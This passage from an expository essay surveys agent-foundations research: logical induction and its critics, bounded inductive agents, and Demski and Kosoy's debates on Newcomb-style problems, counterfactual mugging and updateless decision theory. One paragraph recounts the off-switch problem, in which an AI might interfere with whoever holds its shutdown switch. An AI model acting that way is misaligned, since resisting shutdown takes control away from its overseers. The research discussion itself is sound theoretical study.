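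But half of those first training runs ended with uninformative answers. A model can keep this trader from profiting by giving every claim a probability of 50%, which doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed the problem in the next experiment. These traders look only for contradictions among a few related claims, whereas those in logical induction can profit from any efficiently computable pattern. The experiments therefore show that part of the theory can be useful outside logic, but they don't test its account of learning from deduction.

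#### The objections about time

Another criticism was that the guarantees only described behavior in the limit. One reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave an example from reinforcement learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, systematically overestimates how good its situation is, and researchers had found a correction that improved its performance in practice. The reviewer also pointed out that a system could be certain of something unproved and still meet an asymptotic standard, as long as more computation would correct it. Soares said that such practical research was a good place to focus effort, but that the machine-learning community would do it anyway. He described MIRI's work as using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.

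There might also be no ideal theory to find, or it might come too late. Based on the recent history of AI, one reviewer thought nobody was likely to understand how practical systems reason in such a principled way. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its technical advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Soares didn't expect a principled understanding to arrive by default either. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align advanced AI without one, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

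Ten years later, the reviewer's forecast looks right. Levine reports that even the engineers who design current systems can often follow a system's reasoning only by reading the text it writes as it works. That counts against the hope of redirecting the field, but it leaves open whether the missing understanding will be necessary.

MIRI defended the work by saying that it didn't have to end in a complete theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares appended to his reply, said that progress in AI safety at that time mainly meant "progress in conceptual clarity". His example was an AI's off switch. People joked that holding the switch might be dangerous, since an AI could have reasons to interfere with whoever held it. Researchers then turned the joke into the definite problem of how to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. The first proposed solution failed, but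 Yudkowsky counted it as progress because others now knew what had to be solved.

By that standard, logical induction succeeded by defining precisely what good reasoning about unproved claims could mean. The standard is also hard for outsiders to apply. Soares admitted that choosing which confusion to study depends on mathematical intuitions that are difficult to convey, and he hoped that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would make those intuitions easier to judge.

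### From belief to decision

Logical induction produces probabilities but doesn't make choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar market to choices. In each round $t$, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$. Estimates and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $p_t$. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions.

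**No overestimation.** On average, its estimates don't exceed its rewards in the limit:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \;\le\; 0 .$$

**Coverage.** Every hypothesis in the class has a *test set* $M$, made up of rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. Its record after $T$ rounds is

$$L_T = \sum_{t\in M,\; t\le T}(r_t - p_t).$$

The agent *rejects* the hypothesis in any round where $p_t > e_t$. Either it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or $L_T$ goes to minus infinity as $T$ runs through those rounds.

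So the agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects to get, but only if it keeps testing that hypothesis and the promises keep failing.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on pi. In round $t$, the agent chooses between a guaranteed payment $x_t$ and a bet that pays 1 or 0, according to the $2^t$th binary digit of pi. They assume that the agent can't predict these digits better than chance.

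1. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises $x_t$. It keeps every promise exactly, so its record stays at 0. The agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on its estimate is at least $x_t$.
2. Another always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. Tests pay 0.5 on average, so its record can't fall to minus infinity, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises as close to 1/2 as one likes.
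3. In the limit, then, the estimate is at least the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2. By the first condition the agent must actually earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the certain payment when it is above, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, such an agent earns 0.65 per round in the long run, compared with 0.55 for always taking the payment and 0.5 for always taking the digit. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.9 for the digit overestimates it by 0.4 per test on average, so the agent can keep rejecting it. These results hold even if the agent bets badly at the start.

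Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth, and the highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so it can always afford another test. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do.

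They don't use regret as their standard because lowering regret can also lower reward when payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. In one such problem, the safe option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always plays safe earns 1/2 per round, but the other option would have paid 1, so its regret, in the usual sense for such problems, is 1/2 per round. If it alternates between the options, its regret and reward both fall to 1/4 per round. The two conditions lead the agent to play safe almost always. The regret formula given earlier for policies avoids this problem if the other option's payoff depends on whichever policy is actually playing, so the example is an objection to one definition of regret, not to Kosoy's whole approach.

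The theory contains no proofs or axioms, which suits Kosoy's view that an account of bounded agents doesn't need formal logic. But it omits the practice that Demski wants to describe. A hypothesis builds up a record only in rounds that the agent actually plays, whereas a logical inductor learns from theorems without playing. A hypothesis's program could include practice between rounds, but then the benefit of practice would again be implicit in the choice of hypotheses, much as it is in Demski's "better prior over strategies". Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also guarantee the kind of coherence logical induction provides.

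## Decision problems without a given training sequence

The second part of Demski's essay is about how to judge an agent's decisions. Its test cases are problems in which somebody predicts what the agent will do. The best known is Newcomb's problem, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual version. The agent sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A highly accurate predictor, usually called Omega, has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

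Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects, and recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is already inside. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking one box because it evaluates an action by what the action indicates, and taking one box is a sign that the money is there.

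### Kosoy's challenge

Kosoy thinks this debate wrongly separates deciding from learning. In a comment on Finnveden's post, she argued that a real agent would have had to learn that the predictor is accurate, and that learning normally takes a series of rounds. So she studies the repeated problem. An ordinary reward learner tries both options, finds that one box pays about $1 million and two boxes pay about $1,000, and settles on taking one box. It does so even though the money is in place before it chooses, because its model only links its actions to what it then observes.

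Causal reasoning does better in *XOR blackmail*. An honest blackmailer who can predict the agent finds out whether the agent's house has termites. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if the house has termites and the agent won't pay, or if it has no termites and the agent will pay. Suppose termites infest the house in 1% of rounds and cost $1 million. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only when the house has termites, and loses $10,000 per round on average. An agent that always pays gets a letter in the other 99% of rounds, and loses $10,990 on average. Evidential decision theory still recommends paying once a letter has arrived, since paying is a sign that there are no termites.

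Kosoy's learner has two incomplete models to consider, and its experience never refutes either of them.

- One is the termite model introduced earlier, with its fixed chance $p$. It guarantees an average payoff of $-pc$, here $-\$10{,}000$, if the agent refuses.
- The other model holds that there are no termites whenever the agent pays. It doesn't specify whether a letter will arrive. In the worst case none does, so the agent has nothing to pay and gets termites anyway. The guarantee is only $-c$, or $-\$1$ million.

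The agent acts on the model with the better guarantee, so it learns to refuse. Kosoy describes the first model as holding whether or not a letter has arrived, but it can't hold once a letter has arrived, because an agent that refuses always has termites when it gets one. The model does hold for each round as a whole, before anyone knows whether a letter will come, and that is enough for the guarantee.

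### Logical time

Demski wanted an agent to do such learning in thought, before it physically met the problem. This relies on the idea of *logical time*, which he had introduced in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). For example, a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out an imaginary game, loses it and moves something else. The real move depends on how the imaginary game ended, so it comes later in logical time. Demski meant logical time as an informal aid to thinking and didn't want anyone to define it formally.

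An agent facing a hard decision can therefore look at similar decisions that are small enough to work through, such as the same game with less thinking time for both players. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with a day to think could work out what happens when it and the predictor each have one minute, and then ten. By the time it faced the real boxes, it would have something like a record of earlier rounds, so the one-shot game would resemble a repeated one. Demski suggests that two such agents could play tit-for-tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperating if the other had cooperated in the smaller versions.

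This doesn't guarantee a good result. Demski points out that almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game, including one in which both players nearly always defect. A commenter, dranorter, asked when two agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time. If each imagines a different series of smaller games, they have no shared past to respond to, so an agent playing tit-for-tat has no earlier move to copy.

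Kosoy would instead study a population of learning agents that meet in pairs for one-shot games and see each other's source code. The agents could learn over many meetings to reason about source code, without trying to prove theorems about it.

### Gallagher's criterion

Demski judges agents by a standard that Jack Gallagher suggested to him in conversation. The theorist should analyse a decision problem as a sequence of cases, but the agent deciding one case should neither know nor care what the whole sequence is. The theorist needs the sequence because guarantees about learning only cover the long run, but nobody gives a real agent a list of the mathematical situations that resemble its own. It has its physical history and whatever hypothetical cases it can invent, and must work out which are relevant.

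In *counterlogical mugging*, Omega looks up a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 when asked. Once Omega asks, the digit is even, so paying can only lose money. But an agent that always refuses never gets the $10,000. The original problem, *counterfactual mugging*, uses a coin toss instead of a digit.

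Even and odd digits of pi appear to be equally common, so over many digits an agent that pays earns an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 4{,}950$$

dollars per round. If the sequence contains only the even digits, the same agent loses $100 every time. An agent that refuses earns nothing in either sequence.

#### Two theories that treat problems as sequences

According to Demski, asymptotic decision theory was the first major proposal of this kind. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent with a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models. Each model specifies how the environment would respond to any strategy.

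1. The agent sets aside any model that doesn't match the payoffs it actually gets.
2. From the remaining models, it picks the one that promises the highest payoff.
3. It then follows the strategy that it expects to do best in that model.

A model that overestimates the payoff soon fails the check, so optimism does limited damage as long as the list of models is finite. With an infinite list, the agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be another model in which the shocks stop next time.

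In counterlogical mugging, this agent refuses to pay. It uses a logical inductor to estimate what it will earn in the present round, and by then the inductor has learned that the digit is even, so the agent expects to lose $\$100$ if it pays and nothing if it refuses.

Demski had designed *averaging decision theory* to deal with this failure, in *An approach to logically updateless decisions* (2017). Its agent looks at how each strategy would have done on average so far. Write $\bar U^{B}_{n}$ for the average payoff over the first $n$ problems if the agent had followed strategy $B$ throughout. An agent that used strategy $B_x$ on the previous problem switches to $B_y$ on problem $n$ only if

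$$\bar U^{B_y}_{n-1} > \bar U^{B_x}_{n-1} + \epsilon .$$

The margin $\epsilon$ stops the agent from switching forever between strategies that are almost equally good. With a margin of $10 and a sequence that uses every digit, the agent soon finds that paying averages about $4,950 and refusing averages nothing, and it pays from then on.

Demski proved that the agent's own average converges, and that for every strategy $B$ on its finite list,

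$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\bar U^{A}_{n} \;\ge\; \lim_{n\to\infty}\bar U^{B}_{n}-\epsilon .$$

The theorem assumes that every strategy's average converges and that the sequence is *tail-dependent*, which means that two strategies that eventually make all the same choices have the same long-run average. In the proof, once the averages have nearly stopped changing, every switch takes the agent to a strategy with a higher limit, so it can switch only finitely many times. After its last switch, the agent makes the same choices as one strategy on the list, so by tail-dependence it gets that strategy's long-run average.

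If a single early choice could matter forever, the second condition would fail, and Demski notes that the agent would ignore the lasting effect. He also assumes that the agent can reliably calculate what it would have earned under other strategies, which is itself a hard problem.

#### Why the sequence is cheating

The averaging agent pays when the sequence contains every digit and refuses when it contains only the even ones, even though Omega makes the same request about the same digit in both cases. Its choice changes because the designer chose different cases to include alongside this one. Gallagher called the theory cheating because giving the agent the sequence amounts to giving it the designer's interpretation of its situation. Demski adds that the human trainers must then find a good sequence, which may be no easier than the original problem.

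Gallagher's criterion rules out this solution, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should pay. An agent that doesn't know which sequence it is in has to respond to an even digit the same way in both, so it can't do best in both. The theorist still has to choose one sequence to grade the agent on. In 2017 Demski compared this choice to the choice of a prior and suggested preferring the broader sequence when there is no other information. That favours paying, but it is a rule of thumb, and he had no "universal problem sequence" to offer.

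Kosoy doubts that every capable agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging, because an agent can't learn from observation how Omega responds to what it would have done in a world that didn't happen. She proposes letting the agent commit in advance. It can then observe that commitments to pay are followed by $10,000 about half the time, and her usual methods apply. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world. Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire after a finite time, and Demski agreed that this would work in most cases.

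#### One digit, week after week

Another approach is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which the agent follows the policy that looked best under its original probabilities, even after it has learned more. A UDT agent that initially thinks a coin is fair will pay in counterfactual mugging. UDT is hard to extend to mathematics because, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains, a logical inductor's beliefs don't come from a prior that the agent could go back to.

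Demski later found a problem with UDT even when Omega uses a coin. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case where Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and the UDT agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects readers to feel foolish about paying by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega keeps using the same digit of pi instead of a coin. He also argues that UDT can prevent learning. If the agent's prior gives enough weight to an imaginary world of lizards who reward a certain policy, the agent may follow that policy on Earth however much evidence it has that the lizards don't exist.

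He therefore considers requiring that an agent eventually act as if it had accepted each fact it learns. Such an agent would stop paying when the requests all depend on the same coin toss, but he still wants it to learn to pay when each request uses a new coin. He doesn't fully endorse the requirement, and he offers a toy calculation that also supports limited payment. Omega visits five times but tosses the coin only once, and the agent starts with $500. Suppose the agent's two possible futures bargain and reach the agreement that maximises the product of their final wealth. Paying twice leaves $300 in one future and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million and the other options give less, so the agent pays twice and then stops.

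Kosoy replied in December 2025. She agreed that no agent can both learn and stay perfectly loyal to its prior. She thinks an agent should rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic. It could keep giving weight to the way a coin toss might have gone, but it would come to accept the digits of pi. She believes her current regret criterion implies something like Demski's requirement, but she left the proof for future work.

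### A predictor slower than the agent

Demski and Kosoy disagreed most clearly about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is much slower than the agent. The agent can calculate what the predictor will do, so the contents of the opaque box look like a settled fact, and taking both boxes seems to gain an extra $1,000. If the predictor knows that the agent reasons this way, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent seems to do worse because it can compute more.

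Trial and error can make this worse. *Two Major Obstacles* describes an agent that uses logical induction and occasionally picks an action at random to see what happens. The predictor can't foresee these experiments, so they don't affect its prediction. In every experiment, the greedier action yields slightly more, so the agent learns to choose it and misses the large reward. Asymptotic decision theory avoids this mistake because its models evaluate whole strategies. Even a slow predictor can foresee what "always take one box" will do, so an agent that has found the right model takes one box.

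Kosoy said that the answer depends on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that taking one box for long enough gets the box filled. If it only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will end up taking both boxes. Demski then asked about an agent that hardly values future rounds, perhaps because they are far apart. Kosoy thought such an agent should take both boxes, since it prefers money now. Demski answered that if the predictor can think before the first round, an agent that predictably takes one box gets more money in that round, so impatience is no reason to take both.

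Demski's solution is for the agent to decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow it. To learn when this helps, the agent would spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems sampled at random, trying only to maximise its score in each one. Suppose the agent has an hour to think, and the predictor can follow only the first ten minutes. In the practice problems, the box is full only for agents that settle early on taking just that box. If the agent notices this pattern within ten minutes, it can commit in time. Demski admits that it might notice too late, in which case it can probably do no better than take both boxes.

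Kosoy objected that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so she didn't see how the predictor could be reliable from the first round. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable. If it had met many predictors before, she argued, it would already have learned that taking one box gets the box filled, and ordinary learning would be enough.

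She also doubted that the purely logical version is a fair problem. She had once joked about a "predictor" made of one line of code that always defects, plus a comment saying that it defects only because it knows the other player will defect. Nobody should cooperate with this program to get it to cooperate, and a slow enough predictor is not much better.

It is hard to say exactly what makes a problem fair. A problem can be rigged even if everyone who takes the same action gets the same payoff, which is one natural definition of fairness. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an example in which Omega works out which of two boxes users of a particular decision theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. Anyone who takes the other box gets the money, but users of that theory never take it.

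Even so, Kosoy found the idea of deciding early "sort of reasonable" and showed how a TRL agent could learn it. She treated the problem as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agent cooperates by taking one box and the predictor cooperates by filling it. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too computationally demanding for the predictor. Otherwise, the predictor might defect. Since a TRL agent chooses which programs to run, it can learn the incomplete hypothesis that if it runs no such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates. This guarantees the agent the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the predictor can't be exploited, no strategy does better, and the agent learns to leave its extra computing power unused. For this to work, the agent's prior has to allow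 for programs affecting the outside world when they run, and Kosoy says such a prior has a drawback.

Demski had already conceded that some predictors must be too weak for the agent to care about. He was also willing to stop requiring agents to solve the purely logical cases, and to use versions in which the agent learns from repeated rounds. He still thought it notable that the same problems can be built in logic and in learning theory, and wanted theorists to pay more attention to the analogy. Kosoy's TRL agent plays the predictor many times and so learns to save its computing power. Demski wanted an agent that could learn this by thinking before its first encounter with the predictor, but he did not prove that it would learn soon enough for the predictor to notice.
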